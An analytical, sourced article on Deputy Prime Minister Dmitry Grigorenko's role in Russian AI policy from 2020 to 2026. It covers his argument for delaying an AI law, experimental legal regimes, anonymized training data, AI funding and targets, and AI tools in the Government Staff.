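# Dmitry Grigorenko and the Russian government's approach to AI regulation

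## Grigorenko's career and his powers over AI policy, 2000 to 2024

Dmitry Grigorenko trained as a lawyer and spent most of his career in tax administration. He was a Deputy Prime Minister of Russia and Chief of the Government Staff from 21 January 2020 to 22 October 2026. The Government Staff prepares the Russian cabinet's decisions and checks that ministries carry them out. In May 2024 Grigorenko also took over supervision of digital policy, and with it a large part of the state's policy on artificial intelligence (AI).

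Grigorenko's statements on AI carried weight because he held both jobs at once. Russia had no general AI law until 1 September 2026, when a framework law came into force that sets definitions and powers but leaves the detailed duties to later government acts. Before then, companies had to rely on strategy documents, permits for individual experiments and the responsible officials' public statements to judge whether binding rules were coming. Grigorenko was the responsible official, and his own office prepared the government's bills. President Vladimir Putin relieved him of the post of deputy prime minister on 22 October 2026, as РИА Новости reported in *Путин освободил Григоренко от должности вице-премьера* (2026), and the digital portfolio passed to another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko.

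### From the tax service to the cabinet

Grigorenko was born in 1978 in the Siberian oil town of Nizhnevartovsk. He graduated in law from Kuban State University in 2000 and joined the tax authorities that October as a specialist in a Krasnodar tax office. In 2003 he moved to an inspectorate for the largest taxpayers, and then spent most of a decade working on company profit tax. On 4 October 2013 he became a deputy to Mikhail Mishustin, who then headed the Federal Tax Service. His duties there included collecting tax debt, registering taxpayers and modernising tax offices. The fullest dated account of his career is *Чем известен Дмитрий Григоренко* (2020, since updated), a profile in the Moscow business daily Коммерсантъ.

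According to Век's *Григоренко покидает пост вице-премьера после поддержки президента и премьера* (2026), Grigorenko took part in introducing online cash registers, which report sales to the tax service electronically, and in building electronic services for taxpayers. He therefore came to digital policy with experience of introducing large data systems in government, but with no background in AI research or the technology industry.

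Mishustin became prime minister in January 2020 and brought Grigorenko into the cabinet within days. For the next four years, Grigorenko's policy areas were finance and the reform of state inspections. The European Union and the United Kingdom imposed sanctions on him in early 2022. *Dmitriy Yuryevich GRIGORENKO* reproduces the British government's stated reasons, which include the tax system he introduced in Crimea after Russia annexed it. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved him for a second term on 13 May 2024, and he was reappointed the next day.

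### What the Chief of the Government Staff could do

The rules of the office go back to a government decree of 1 June 2004, *О регламенте Правительства Российской Федерации и Положении об аппарате Правительства Российской Федерации*, which covers the cabinet's rules of procedure and the statute of its Staff. A government statement of 30 October 2026, carried by Агентство «Москва» in *Мишустин утвердил распределение обязанностей между вице-премьерами*, lists the chief's functions. Mishustin approved that list for Grigorenko's successor, Irina Okladnikova, so it is not a record of Grigorenko's own duties, and some items may be new.

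Under the list, the Chief of the Government Staff organises the government's work on bills, drafts cabinet decisions and instructions from the prime minister, and deals with both chambers of parliament and with the Accounts Chamber, the state auditor. The chief also monitors how federal laws and presidential orders are carried out, checks whether ministries do what the cabinet has decided, and has general control over the national projects, the state's large federal spending programmes.

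These functions give the chief of the Staff a role in almost every stage of an AI bill. After a ministry writes the draft, the Staff prepares the cabinet's decision on it and can readily ask for changes or let the bill rest at that point. If the cabinet sends the bill to the Duma, the Staff manages the government's dealings with the deputies. Once the law is in force, the Staff can press ministries to issue the decrees and ministry orders without which a framework law has little practical effect. The chief cannot enact anything alone, since parliament passes laws and the President signs them. The chief's power lies mostly in preparation, timing and follow-up, which give an official who thinks a law premature considerable influence over it.

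Grigorenko ran the Staff without the digital portfolio from 2020 to 2024. He then held both for about two and a half years, when his views on AI regulation mattered most. In October 2026, Okladnikova took over the Staff but not the digital portfolio.

### How digital policy and AI came to Grigorenko

Chernyshenko was deputy prime minister for the digital economy from 2020. He had founded several IT companies, headed the organising committee of the Sochi Winter Olympics and run the holding company Gazprom-Media (Internet Governance Forum, *Mr Dmitry Chernyshenko*). Responsibility for digital policy moved to Grigorenko when Mishustin formed a new cabinet in May 2024. The government published Mishustin's proposals on 11 May, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted the statement in English. Under the proposals, Grigorenko would keep finance and inspections and take on digital development, communications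 and antimonopoly policy.

Mishustin's press secretary, Boris Belyakov, said the IT industry had grown quickly under Chernyshenko despite sanctions, and the task was now to use the platforms and mechanisms it had created. Grigorenko, who had already been responsible for digitalising the state's own work, would therefore oversee the digital transformation of public administration, key economic sectors and the social sphere. Belyakov did not mention AI in the statement. The government announced a shift from building the industry to applying its products, and Grigorenko took on AI as one of those products.

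Mishustin settled the final division of duties on 20 May, and it differed from the proposal. Antimonopoly policy went to another deputy prime minister, Alexander Novak, according to Interfax's *Novak to take charge of economic development, investment policy and countersanctions* (2024). Grigorenko did not receive full responsibility for AI. Chernyshenko continued to oversee support for AI research and development and the training of AI specialists, along with science and higher education, according to Interfax's *Russian PM divides duties between his deputies* (2024). That report does not list Grigorenko's duties, but together with the statement of 11 May it suggests that he became responsible for the use of AI in government and the economy.

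Grigorenko's portfolio explicitly included AI by 18 December 2024 at the latest. That day, Mishustin divided among his deputies a set of "high-tech areas", fields in which the government signs agreements of intent with companies. Grigorenko received artificial intelligence, mobile networks, quantum computing, quantum communications and two areas of software, while First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov coordinated the whole set, as Interfax reported in *Russian Deputy PM Manturov to oversee matters to develop individual high-tech areas* (2024).

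The fullest description of Grigorenko's portfolio is in the statement of 30 October 2026, when he lost it. The portfolio covered the national project "Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State", the digital transformation of public administration apart from inspections, the conditions for digitalising industry and social services, and state policy on the introduction, development and use of AI. Мамров (2026), in *Чернышенко расширил полномочия и будет курировать цифровизацию России*, notes that Grigorenko had overseen this field before, and CNews' *Российские ИТ и телеком вернулись к прежнему куратору в Правительстве* (2026) presents the transfer as a return to its earlier holder. The 2026 wording is broader than anything in the 2024 announcements, and it is uncertain whether Grigorenko had the full AI policy brief from the first day or acquired it in steps.

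The government already favored light rules for AI before Grigorenko took over the policy. In mid-May 2024, Chernyshenko, then a candidate for reappointment, said the government was focused on a "regulatory paradise" for Russian developers and on the safe mass introduction of AI, TASS reported in *Economic effect from introducing AI to surpass $10.9 bln*.

### Who else made AI policy

A Russian deputy prime minister coordinates ministries but does not run them, and Grigorenko had to deal with several other centres of power on AI. The highest was President Putin, who sets the national goals by decree, approves the AI strategy and issues instructions that the government must carry out, sometimes on quite small matters. For example, an instruction of January 2023 led officials to look for more territories in which to test unmanned aircraft (Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, 2025, *What is “Regulatory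 Path” for Russia?*).

Two ministries shared the daily work. One was the Ministry of Digital Development, Communications and Mass Media (the digital ministry), which later drafted the 2026 AI bill. Its minister, Maksut Shadayev, kept his post in 2024. Even this ministry did not answer to Grigorenko alone, because Chernyshenko continued to supervise its mass media work after May 2024.

The other was the Ministry of Economic Development. An undated notice from its Department of Strategic Development and Innovations, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Development of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that without state attention Russia could miss a technological breakthrough and see other countries divide the world market. According to CSET's summary, the notice makes the ministry the Russian government's main AI policymaking body, with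 plans to fund research, acquire data and hardware, and develop new methods of regulation. It also announces an AI subcommittee co-chaired by Economy Minister Maxim Reshetnikov and Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

The economy ministry kept its innovation department when Grigorenko took the digital portfolio. In November 2024 that department and the ministry's department of digital development and data economy both reported to Maxim Kolesnikov, whom Mishustin had just made first deputy minister, according to Interfax's *Russian PM promotes Maxim Kolesnikov to first deputy economy minister* (2024).

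Gref's chairmanship indicates how close business was to policy. Sberbank, which the state controls, and the search company Yandex develop the best-known Russian language models, so the firms with the most to lose from strict rules were also the ones whose expertise the government needed. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova, who describe Russian regulation as balanced, all work for Sberbank, which may have influenced their view. Businesses had also proposed legislation themselves. In late 2016, Grishin Robotics and Dmitry Grishin, a co-founder of the internet company Mail.ru, proposed a bill on robots, mainly, they said, to start a discussion.

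The Duma played a small part in AI policy before 2025. It had passed laws on particular questions, including the 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, which are time-limited permissions to test a technology under rules that depart from ordinary law. A multi-party working group of deputies began work on a general AI bill only in spring 2025, according to *AI Regulation in Russia* (2025) by the consultancy Kesarev.

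### The national AI strategy

All of these bodies nominally worked towards the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence to 2030, which Putin approved by Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019, three months before Grigorenko joined the cabinet. Putin heavily revised the strategy by Decree No. 124 of 15 February 2024, and Grigorenko took over digital policy three months later.

The revision updated the text to cover generative AI. Neznamov and colleagues count ten new definitions, including large foundation models and large generative models, and new sections on support for developers, research, skills, the introduction of AI across the economy, trustworthy AI and regulation. Under the revision, the state is to guarantee demand for cloud computing and offer providers cheap loans for equipment. Companies that want certain subsidies will have to adopt AI, and every national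 project and public programme is to include it. Chernyshenko put the economic effect of AI in Russian industries at more than 1 trillion roubles by May 2024 and more than 11 trillion by 2030.

The revised strategy lists 28 areas of work on regulation, up from nine in the original. It calls for a comprehensive system of legal rules for developing AI and using it safely, but most of the specific tasks involve removing obstacles. Developers are to get access to more data, mainly through anonymization, which alters personal and health data so that nobody can tie them to a person without further information. Lawmakers are to lift unjustified restrictions on large generative models and define the limits of developers' responsibility. Voluntary AI ethics rules are to be improved alongside the law.

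The cabinet had prepared for this at a strategy session on 26 September 2023, which Mishustin chaired. The government aimed to make Russia a comfortable jurisdiction for safe AI through a "hybrid" approach that mixed law, ethics codes and technical standards. Neznamov and colleagues list three related results for 2030: Russia should have adapted the best foreign regulatory practice, removed excessive administrative barriers and gained influence over international rules. None of these is easy to measure or requires a single AI law, though the call for a comprehensive system could support one. Officials could therefore cite the same strategy as a reason to legislate or to wait.

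There is little evidence that Grigorenko had a part in revising the strategy. Chernyshenko held the digital portfolio when Putin signed the revision. Grigorenko ran the Government Staff, which prepares cabinet papers and monitors presidential orders, so drafts or comments very likely passed through his office. This is an inference from his job and does not show whether he shaped the content. When the press secretary, Belyakov, explained in May 2024 why Grigorenko suited the digital portfolio, he cited the digitalisation of public administration and experience with IT systems but did not mention the strategy.

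Grigorenko's documented role is in carrying out AI policy. Much of the earlier programme was ending as he arrived. A government framework for regulating AI and robotics, adopted in August 2020, ran to 2024. Neznamov and colleagues found that the authorities had fulfilled somewhat more than half of its provisions by the end of that year. The national programme "Digital Economy", which contained a federal AI project, expired in December 2024. The Data Economy national project replaced it under Grigorenko's supervision. Kesarev describes the new project's AI component as a continuation of the strategy and an attempt at "catch-up development" under sanctions. In March 2026 Grigorenko also became head of a new government subcommittee on AI, as the law firm KKMP reported in *The Russian government has established a subcommittee on the development and implementation* (2026).

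In the summer of 2025, Neznamov and colleagues still treated the February 2024 text as current. Any further revision would have needed Putin's signature. Grigorenko could decide how quickly the government worked through the 28 areas and which of them required a law.

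## The case against an early AI law, and the test regimes used instead, 2024 to 2025

In February 2025 Grigorenko said that it was too early for Russia to regulate AI by law. The fullest account, *Россия откладывает регулирование искусственного интеллекта на два года* (2025), on the Russian news site www1.ru, quotes him directly only once, as saying that the government did not believe "that now is the time to start with regulation" of how people develop and apply AI. In paraphrase, it reports that Russia would adopt no AI legislation for the next two years, because premature restrictions could slow the technology and the government first wanted to see how other countries fared. It also reports a warning against proposing rules too early or too late, which it attributes to the government but not to Grigorenko by name.

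The two-year period may have been Grigorenko's own forecast or the site's reading of a less specific remark. Taken literally, it would have lasted until February 2027, about five months after the framework law came into force.

Grigorenko was arguing against a general law on AI, and the statement left room for narrower rules. In December 2024, according to the same report, the government had sent the Duma a proposal to make developers insure their liability for harm. Developers of medical AI already had to register their software as a medical product, and a 2023 law required websites to tell users when an algorithm was recommending content to them, as Neznamov and colleagues describe.

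### The reasons for waiting

Grigorenko explained his thinking more fully in September 2026, in an interview with the state news service Вести. According to *Все технологии, так или иначе, рождаются не по правилам, заявил Григоренко* (2026), he said that nobody hands programmers a set of rules before asking them to invent something. He argued that technology comes first and rules follow, and that regulating at the start only slows development. This is broadly right as history, but it does not establish when the early stage ends. By February 2025, Sberbank and Yandex had been offering chatbots to the Russian public for more than a year.

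Russia's National AI Development Center, a body under the government, surveyed people in the AI field in 2021 and 2023. Neznamov and colleagues report that the share who saw regulation as a major obstacle fell from 35% to 22%. This suggests that developers' main difficulties lay elsewhere, but they worked under light rules, so the survey is not evidence of how a strict law would have affected them. Kesarev lists export restrictions, a sharp drop in venture investment and the emigration of skilled staff as difficulties, and a decision not to legislate did not remove them.

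Academic lawyers made a more careful case for delay. Buryaga, Djuzhoma and Artemenko (2025), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Model*, argue that the state cannot write good rules for systems it does not yet understand, and that no single federal law could cover so many different technologies. They prefer to build the rules in stages and rely meanwhile on technical standards and voluntary codes, or "soft law". By April 2025, 335 businesses and 21 Russian public bodies had joined the national AI ethics code of 2021. The law firm SEAMLESS, in *Development of AI regulations in Russia* (2025), likewise reported that experts saw no immediate need for comprehensive regulation. The weakness of this approach is that the ethics code is only advisory, so it gives people harmed by an AI system no new claim against the company responsible.

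Grigorenko's wish to learn from other countries made good sense in February 2025. The first prohibitions in the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 February, and most duties on high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026 or August 2027, so nobody could yet know how the Act would affect European developers. In September 2026 Grigorenko told Вести that Europe had introduced strict rules, that these had slowed the technology, and that Europeans were now discussing their repeal. His claim that the rules had slowed the technology is hard to accept, because even on the original timetable the first high-risk duties would have applied for less than two months by then. Europe had also trailed the United States in AI investment well before the Act, so its weak position is poor evidence of the Act's effects.

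The warning against acting too late is the least developed part of the argument. As reported, it included no test for when to act, such as a number of users or a level of harm, so the government could defend almost any date. In April 2026, Grigorenko said that the moment for "certain rules" had come, according to TASS.

### The case for legislating sooner

Members of parliament had been asking for an AI law since before Grigorenko took over digital policy. In April 2024 Alexander Khinshtein, then chair of the Duma's information policy committee, said that AI needed a separate law that did not hamper its development. He welcomed the ethical declarations that businesses had signed but pointed out that only two Russian laws mentioned AI, and only in passing, according to Interfax's *AI law necessary in Russia* (2024). A month later members of the upper house held a round table on the abuse of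 AI. They worried about fraudsters using neural networks to empty people's bank accounts, and about national security, because Russia's adversaries were developing many of the systems, according to an editorial in Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2024).

These worries soon took the form of a draft law. Public discussion of a bill "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia" began in February 2025, the same month in which Grigorenko advised waiting. A working group of legal scholars, technical experts and IT companies had written it. Buryaga and colleagues set out its main provisions:

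- The bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans those that threaten the security of people, society or the state, or that violate fundamental rights.
- Developers and operators answer for harm to life, health or property, and operators of high-risk systems must carry insurance.
- AI systems must carry a label.
- Copyright in a work made with AI goes to the person who made an essential creative contribution, or to the system's operator if nobody did.

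The deputy Andrey Svintsov wanted to begin with labels on AI-generated content and called control over such content inevitable, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). Labels would address deepfakes, convincing fake recordings or images of real people, but they work best with companies that follow the rules, and fraudsters have every reason to leave them off. The bill's liability provisions had a firmer basis. Under existing law, a person harmed by an AI system might have to work out whether the developer, the operator or the user was at fault, and the bill would have settled much of that in advance.

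The bill resembled the EU's AI Act in its risk classes and bans. The Act combines a general law with controlled tests, since it requires every member state to run at least one regulatory sandbox. Supporters of waiting nevertheless often contrasted the European approach with Russia's flexible test regimes. Buryaga and colleagues note that some Russian lawyers had proposed a middle course, in which parliament would set the general principles at once and leave the technical requirements to subordinate acts. The 2026 law took roughly that form.

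The nearest thing to an official reply came from the government as a whole. In spring 2025 it drafted a response to a separate bill that would have toughened penalties for crimes committed with AI. According to a May report by www1.ru (2025), the government called the bill premature, arguing that AI needed a systematic approach and that isolated amendments could create legal uncertainty. This was a reasonable objection to a single amendment, but it fitted awkwardly with Grigorenko's position, because three months earlier he had said that comprehensive treatment should wait. The draft probably passed through his office, though the wording may not be his.

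In August 2025 the digital ministry also presented a draft concept for regulating AI until 2030, which it had prepared with an alliance of large companies in the field. Its principles covered trust, technological sovereignty and a ban on causing harm, but it proposed no specific legislation, according to www1.ru (2025). At the time, Kesarev expected the Duma's working group to produce its first substantive results in the autumn.

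### How an experimental legal regime works

With no general AI law yet in place, the government relied on experimental legal regimes. The Duma passed the law that created them, Federal Law No. 258-FZ, on 22 July 2020, and it took effect on 28 January 2021. By then, officials had chosen the first eight projects, including self-driving cars, cargo drones, automated hotels and contactless medical examinations, according to *Russia introduces regulatory sandboxes for digital innovation*, a notice from the Association of European Businesses. A separate regime for AI had started in Moscow on 1 July 2020 under a different federal law.

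To start a test regime, a company or individual entrepreneur submits a project for approval, according to Law.asia's *Development of AI regulations in Russia*. The technology must be on a government list of ten types and about fifty subtypes, which includes machine learning, computer vision and language models. The Ministry of Economic Development considers the application. If it succeeds, the cabinet issues a resolution that establishes the regime and approves its programme, which sets the terms of the test. These resolutions passed through Grigorenko's office, while the economy ministry ran the scheme from day to day.

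The resolution lifts particular rules that obstruct the test and leaves the rest of the law in force. A companion law of July 2021 added the possible exemptions to other statutes. For example, participants may process anonymized data without the consent of the people it came from. Those who test AI in health care may be exempt from certain requirements for an ethics committee and an expert council. The health care exemption matters because ethics committees exist to protect patients from badly designed trials.

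A regime lasts for a fixed term. Participants report their results, and officials can then propose changing the general rules to let everyone do what the participants did. If the rules do not change, the ordinary restrictions return when the term ends. Draft decrees of September 2024 also gave the economy ministry the power to suspend a participant before the term ends, after a ministry commission had assessed the damage done by AI, www1.ru reported that month.

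That power followed from the main reform of the system, Federal Law No. 169-FZ of 8 July 2024. In December 2021, Putin had asked the government to establish who was responsible for harm caused by AI and to work out a common approach to insurance. The Duma passed the amendments on 19 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Bill establishing Digital Innovation and AI in Experimental Legal Regimes*. Grigorenko had received the digital portfolio about five weeks earlier, so he inherited most of this work.

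Since the amendments came into force on 5 January 2025, every programme has had to include liability insurance for participating businesses, covering harm to life, health or property. According to an official summary of Law No. 169-FZ, the programme must also specify who may use any intellectual property that the test produces. The law firm Zuykov notes that participants keep records of the AI technologies they use and the people responsible for them, so that an injured person can find out whom to sue. If AI causes harm, a commission investigates the circumstances and issues an opinion, following a procedure set out in an economy ministry order of 26 November 2024. The amendments also lengthened the permitted terms and dropped a requirement that applicants have no criminal record.

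These provisions answered part of the case for an AI law. *Civil liability insurance for harm caused by the introduction of artificial intelligence* (Battakhov and Ovchinnikova, 2024) treats them as a significant change. However, they protect only people harmed by a participant in a test regime, not users of ordinary commercial chatbots. The ministry that promotes the regimes also sets the rules for investigating their failures, so an investigation may not be fully independent.

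### Driverless vehicles as a test case

Driverless vehicles have been tested the longest under the system. On 9 March 2022 the government established a regime that allowed a Yandex company to test cars on public roads. In parts of Moscow, in the technology town of Innopolis and in the Sirius federal territory, a test driver had to sit in the driver's seat or beside it. At Innopolis and at the Skolkovo innovation center near Moscow, the cars could also run with nobody inside, while an operator set the route and kept control remotely.

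A second regime, dated 17 October 2022, opened the M-11 motorway between Moscow and Saint Petersburg to driverless trucks for three years. The truck maker KAMAZ took part, along with technology and haulage firms and the logistics businesses of two large retailers, and the state road company Avtodor ran the infrastructure. By 2025 the permission also covered the M-12 motorway and the ring road around Moscow. A third regime, dated 29 December 2022, allowed driverless transport services in several regions.

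The regimes gave companies legal access to public roads, and the freight tests spread from one motorway to a connected network. The regimes were also supposed to prepare permanent rules, but had not yet done so even in this field, their best developed. According to Neznamov and colleagues, the federal law on highly automated vehicles was still a draft in July 2025, more than three years after the first regime began. Supporters of waiting could answer that driverless trucks are dangerous and that the state was right to take its time.

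The system stayed small. Russia had 16 test regimes in September 2024, when the ministry was considering eight more applications, some of them for AI in health care and car sharing. Buryaga and colleagues still counted 16 in spring 2025. Thirteen concerned unmanned transport. www1.ru describes these as regimes for unmanned aircraft, while Buryaga and colleagues describe them as regimes for unmanned vehicles, including the road tests. The wider description fits the resolutions better. At least one other regime, from December 2022, covers the collection of data on patients' diagnoses and health.

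The burden of testing may be one reason for the low number. Kovalenko (2025), in *Experimental Legal Regime*, describes testing under a regime as a complex, multi-stage process with organisational, technical and financial demands. Large firms can meet these more easily than small ones. Yefremov, in *Development prospects of experimental legal regulation*, finds the rules on legal experiments fragmented and too weakly tied to Russia's national goals.

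The subject matter of the test regimes limits their relevance to the argument about an AI law more than their number does. Most of them tested vehicles, while the dispute in parliament was largely about generated content, fraud and liability for systems already on sale. The government could learn little about those issues from testing trucks on the M-11. Under Grigorenko's policy of waiting, it therefore depended on foreign experience for most of what it hoped to learn about generative AI.

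### Anonymized data for training AI

Access to data was the other main part of the policy. Developers wanted to train AI on records held by companies and public bodies, but Russian law restricts the use of personal data. In December 2020, Putin had instructed the government to solve this. After long discussions, parliament adopted Federal Law No. 233-FZ, dated 8 August 2024, three months after Grigorenko took the digital portfolio. The law took effect in September 2025.

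The law lets the digital ministry demand data from any "operator", which in Russian law means an organisation or person that processes personal data. An operator that receives a demand must anonymise the data itself and upload the result to a state information system. The ministry's system then combines the uploads into datasets grouped by shared attributes. Biometric data is exempt, as is certain sensitive data that participants in test regimes already process. Moscow's city government may form regional datasets in a similar way.

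Developers cannot download these datasets. They must work inside the state system, and the law let the government decide whom to admit and on what terms. This lowers the risk of leaks but also limits what the data can be used for. Tables of anonymized attributes can help train a model that predicts traffic or demand for hospital beds, but they are much less useful for a large language model, which needs vast amounts of text and a lot of computing power close to the data.

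The test regimes offered a second route to data, since their participants could already process anonymized data without consent. Participants in Moscow's regime had access to anonymized datasets from 2020. The 2024 law extended this arrangement from a few approved participants to the whole country, with the state as intermediary.

Privacy is the most serious objection. The information needed to link anonymized data to a person often exists elsewhere. A record without a name may still show a district, an age and an unusual illness, and someone with a second database may be able to supply the name. The law requires that later processing not identify anyone, which is difficult to guarantee once a single system holds data from many sources. Such a system is also attractive to hackers and to officials who want the data for other purposes. In 2020, during an earlier debate on personal data, the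 law firm Gowling WLG warned that gaps in Russian legislation could lead to abuse of power by the authorities and by the accredited operators with access to the data.

Businesses that hold data have different grounds for complaint. A bank or a mobile network must anonymize its data, may be giving competitors something it spent years collecting, and has to trust the state to keep the result secure. If the government admits them, smaller developers stand to gain most from the law, because they have no such data of their own.

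It is unclear how much developers have used the system since September 2025. In the interviews of September 2026, a year after the law took effect, Grigorenko called access to data, including the state's own, a very important question, Вести reported. He named it alongside the subordinate acts that officials were then preparing for the new AI law. His remark suggests that the 2024 law had not settled the question of access.

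## Funding, targets and the use of AI in government, 2025 to 2026

While Grigorenko held back from a general AI law, he pressed ministries, regions and companies to use the technology. He did this through new committees and several hundred numerical targets. The main source of funding was the Data Economy national project.

### Federal, regional and company money

The national project consists of nine federal projects, one of them for AI. The others cover internet access, digital public administration, social services, domestic technology, applied research, staff training, cybersecurity and state statistics, according to *"Data Economy and Digital Transformation of the State" National project* on the regional government site digital.tatarstan.ru. The money pays for electronic services, introducing AI into the economy and public administration, support for AI start-ups and student training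 with IT companies. Kesarev found that the AI project, which runs to 2030, particularly emphasizes skills and education.

The federal AI project receives a small part of the government's digital spending. The draft budget that the government sent to the Duma on 30 September 2026 gives the project 8.7 billion roubles in 2027, 12.9 billion in 2028 and 13.6 billion in 2029, according to РИА Новости's *На проект "Искусственный интеллект" выделят более 35 миллиардов рублей* (2026). The total is about 35 billion roubles, or roughly $400 million. CNews reported that over the same three years the digital ministry's programmes are to cost more than 1 trillion roubles, and maintaining the state's internet control systems is to cost 68 billion. Ministries also buy AI systems from other budget lines, so total federal spending on AI is higher than the project's budget.

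In November 2025, amendments to the draft budget directed 44.6 billion roubles to the national project, according to www1.ru's *Минфин внёс поправки в проект федерального бюджета на 2026 год* (2025). Eleven months later the government cut the project's planned funding for 2026 to 2028 by about 28 billion roubles, while digital public administration and network infrastructure gained 48.6 billion, according to CNews' *Финансирование «Экономики данных» сократили на 28 миллиардов* (2026). If both gains fell inside the national project, its other parts lost about 77 billion on balance. The digital ministry called the cut a routine update of spending plans. It is unclear how much of the loss fell on AI.

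On 17 November 2026, after Grigorenko had left office, Ведомости's *Власти могут увеличить бюджет федпроекта «Искусственный интеллект» на 60%* (2026) reported that the government might raise the federal AI project's budget by 60%, with priority for the use of domestic neural networks across the economy. If the increase applied to the three-year total, the budget would reach about 56 billion roubles.

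Regions also spend their own money on AI. Tatarstan plans to spend 5 billion roubles between 2026 and 2030, including on two laboratories, a chatbot for farmers and software to check schoolchildren's homework, according to Ilya Nachvin of *Realnoe Vremya*. That averages about 1 billion roubles a year, which would be more than a tenth of the federal AI project's budget for 2027.

Company spending is also separate, although the state's control of Sberbank blurs the line between public and private spending. Venture investment has fallen sharply since 2022, leaving start-ups with fewer private investors. РИА Новости reported that in August 2026 the government was working on additional support for especially significant AI projects.

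### The AI Development Center and the subcommittee

On 9 June 2025 Grigorenko's office announced an Artificial Intelligence Development Center, which he would oversee, according to Interfax's *Russia setting up Artificial Intelligence Development Center* (2025). The government set it up as a project office inside its Analytical Center. The National AI Development Center, which surveyed developers in 2021 and 2023, was a different, earlier body.

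The new center's main task was to find AI systems that already worked safely somewhere in Russia and spread them to other agencies and regions. It would also advise public bodies, coordinate them with business and organise international cooperation. It could decide which systems to recommend, but the announcement mentioned no power to make a ministry adopt one. Although the center's main purpose was to promote AI, Grigorenko's office also gave it the task of regulating the security of AI technology, four months after he had called an AI law premature.

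The subcommittee on AI had more authority because its members included the ministers who would have to carry out its decisions. Mishustin approved the membership on 6 March 2026. Grigorenko headed the subcommittee, which included eight ministers, among them those for health, industry, energy and agriculture, and officials from the defence ministry and the Federal Security Service. According to KKMP, the subcommittee chooses the priority areas for AI, coordinates the ministries' work and plans data centers and state support. It also draws up criteria for what counts as a Russian AI model, a question the 2026 law addressed with its categories of sovereign and national models.

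The subcommittee sits below a presidential commission that Putin created by decree to coordinate and monitor AI development across the country. Grigorenko co-chaired the commission with Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the Presidential Administration, according to *Григоренко: Разработаны показатели по внедрению ИИ для всех отраслей экономики* (2026) in the government newspaper Российская газета. Below the subcommittee, each regional head leads a task force that sends proposals to the federal level.

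The State Council's commission on the data economy gave the regions a second channel. Its head, Moscow region governor Andrei Vorobyov, also sat on Grigorenko's subcommittee. In February 2026 Grigorenko proposed that the commission become the single point for collecting regional experience with AI, according to Business Magazine's *Russian regions to increase exchange of AI implementation experience* (2026). It would also gather the regions' comments on the AI bill.

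Grigorenko helped lead the commission that set the direction, headed the subcommittee that divided the work, and oversaw the center that recommended the systems. This probably made decisions faster, but it left few people outside his area of responsibility to judge the results.

### Targets for adoption

In June 2026 Grigorenko told the State Council commission that Russia had nearly 200 targets for the use of AI in 13 key sectors that year. Twenty federal bodies were responsible for meeting them, according to IIS, a Russian institute that studies the information society. Agencies enter their progress on each milestone into a state information system. The Analytical Center and a second state body, the Center for Expertise and Conducting Information Systems, then verify the entries.

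This procedure can catch late or missing reports. It is less reliable for judging whether AI has helped, because the agencies report on themselves and the Analytical Center also houses the office that promotes AI. A review by the Accounts Chamber, which does not answer to the government, would be more credible.

Meanwhile, the government was preparing a longer set of indicators for a national plan that Putin had ordered it to write with the regions. In July Grigorenko said that indicators were ready for 19 sectors, including finance, tourism and agriculture, and that more than 350 agencies and organisations were discussing them. He wanted the indicators to measure real effects, such as higher profits and revenue or lower costs.

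Российская газета reported that by 30 September the subcommittee was considering more than 170 indicators for 2027 to 2030, covering 16 sectors and 32 agencies. Officials may have merged or dropped three sectors since July. The plan also proposed changing specific rules that slow AI down, including those on data access, and introducing measures to support developers and companies that adopt the technology.

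Grigorenko said that the plan would let the government move from counting AI products to assessing their real effect. This was a sensible change, since an agency can meet a target for pilot projects with systems that nobody uses. Profit is harder to interpret, because a factory's costs may fall after it installs AI for other reasons, such as cheaper energy or the closure of an old workshop. To isolate the effect of AI, officials would need to compare the factory with similar ones that did not adopt it.

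The June statement gave the number of targets but not how many the agencies had met. The results Grigorenko cited at the time covered the whole IT industry, whose revenue grew by 14% in 2025 and whose exports were rising by about 20% a year. Much of that growth may have been unrelated to AI. *Экономический эффект от внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2025), by researchers at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, found that only a relatively small share of enterprises were using AI successfully. It predicted mass adoption in the period to 2035, which extends five years beyond the national plan.

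### AI in the Government Staff and in ministries

Grigorenko used his own office, the Government Staff, to demonstrate the use of AI in government. The Staff began to introduce AI in about autumn 2025, and on 16 June 2026 his press service announced that tests of Russian AI services had succeeded and that every unit would now receive them. RT's *В аппарате правительства протестировали отечественные ИИ-сервисы* (2026) reports that the services checked draft documents for excessive requirements, summarised court practice and predicted where ministries were likely to disagree. These tasks are close to the Staff's core work. The announcement did not name the models behind the services.

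In July Grigorenko put the number of services at 40 and said he tested them personally, according to Кашеварова (2026) in *Григоренко рассказал, что в аппарате правительства РФ внедряют 40 сервисов с ИИ*. He also had a microphone installed in his office to process meetings and produce draft minutes. CNews reported in October that the next step would be "proactive" networks that help staff without waiting for a request.

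Grigorenko claimed double-digit productivity gains from AI at a digital ministry forum, which CNews covered on 7 October, and repeated the claim in an interview that Вести published on 15 October. There he said that when AI handles all routine operations, decisions are made several times faster and productivity grows "by double-digit figures". He gave no baseline, period or method of measurement.

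Without them, the claim is hard to assess. Double-digit growth could mean anything from 10% to 99%. If drafting a document takes up only part of an official's day, decisions could become several times faster while productivity rises much less. A proper test would compare the time staff spend on similar documents with and without AI, including time spent correcting mistakes. Grigorenko was already enthusiastic before the trial ended. A Вести headline of 26 March 2026 has him calling the efficiency gains in the Staff "crazy".

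When the finance ministry and Sberbank agreed in June 2025 to work together on AI for the budget process, Finance Minister Anton Siluanov said that a pilot of the bank's AI agent had reduced the load on staff at peak periods by up to 70% in some cases, www1.ru reported. The average reduction was probably much lower.

The role of AI in public services is less clear. In April 2026, according to a Вести headline, Grigorenko spoke of introducing AI so that Russians could receive universal state services. He also explained how the state services portal, Gosuslugi, groups services around "life situations", with 17 services in one place. This saves people from finding each service separately, but it does not require AI.

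### Grigorenko's views on adoption, fear and jobs

In June 2026 Grigorenko said the government's main task was to stop discussing how wonderful AI was and start using it, especially in industry. He argued that AI makes products and buildings cheaper and quicker to complete, and gives those who work with it a strong competitive advantage.

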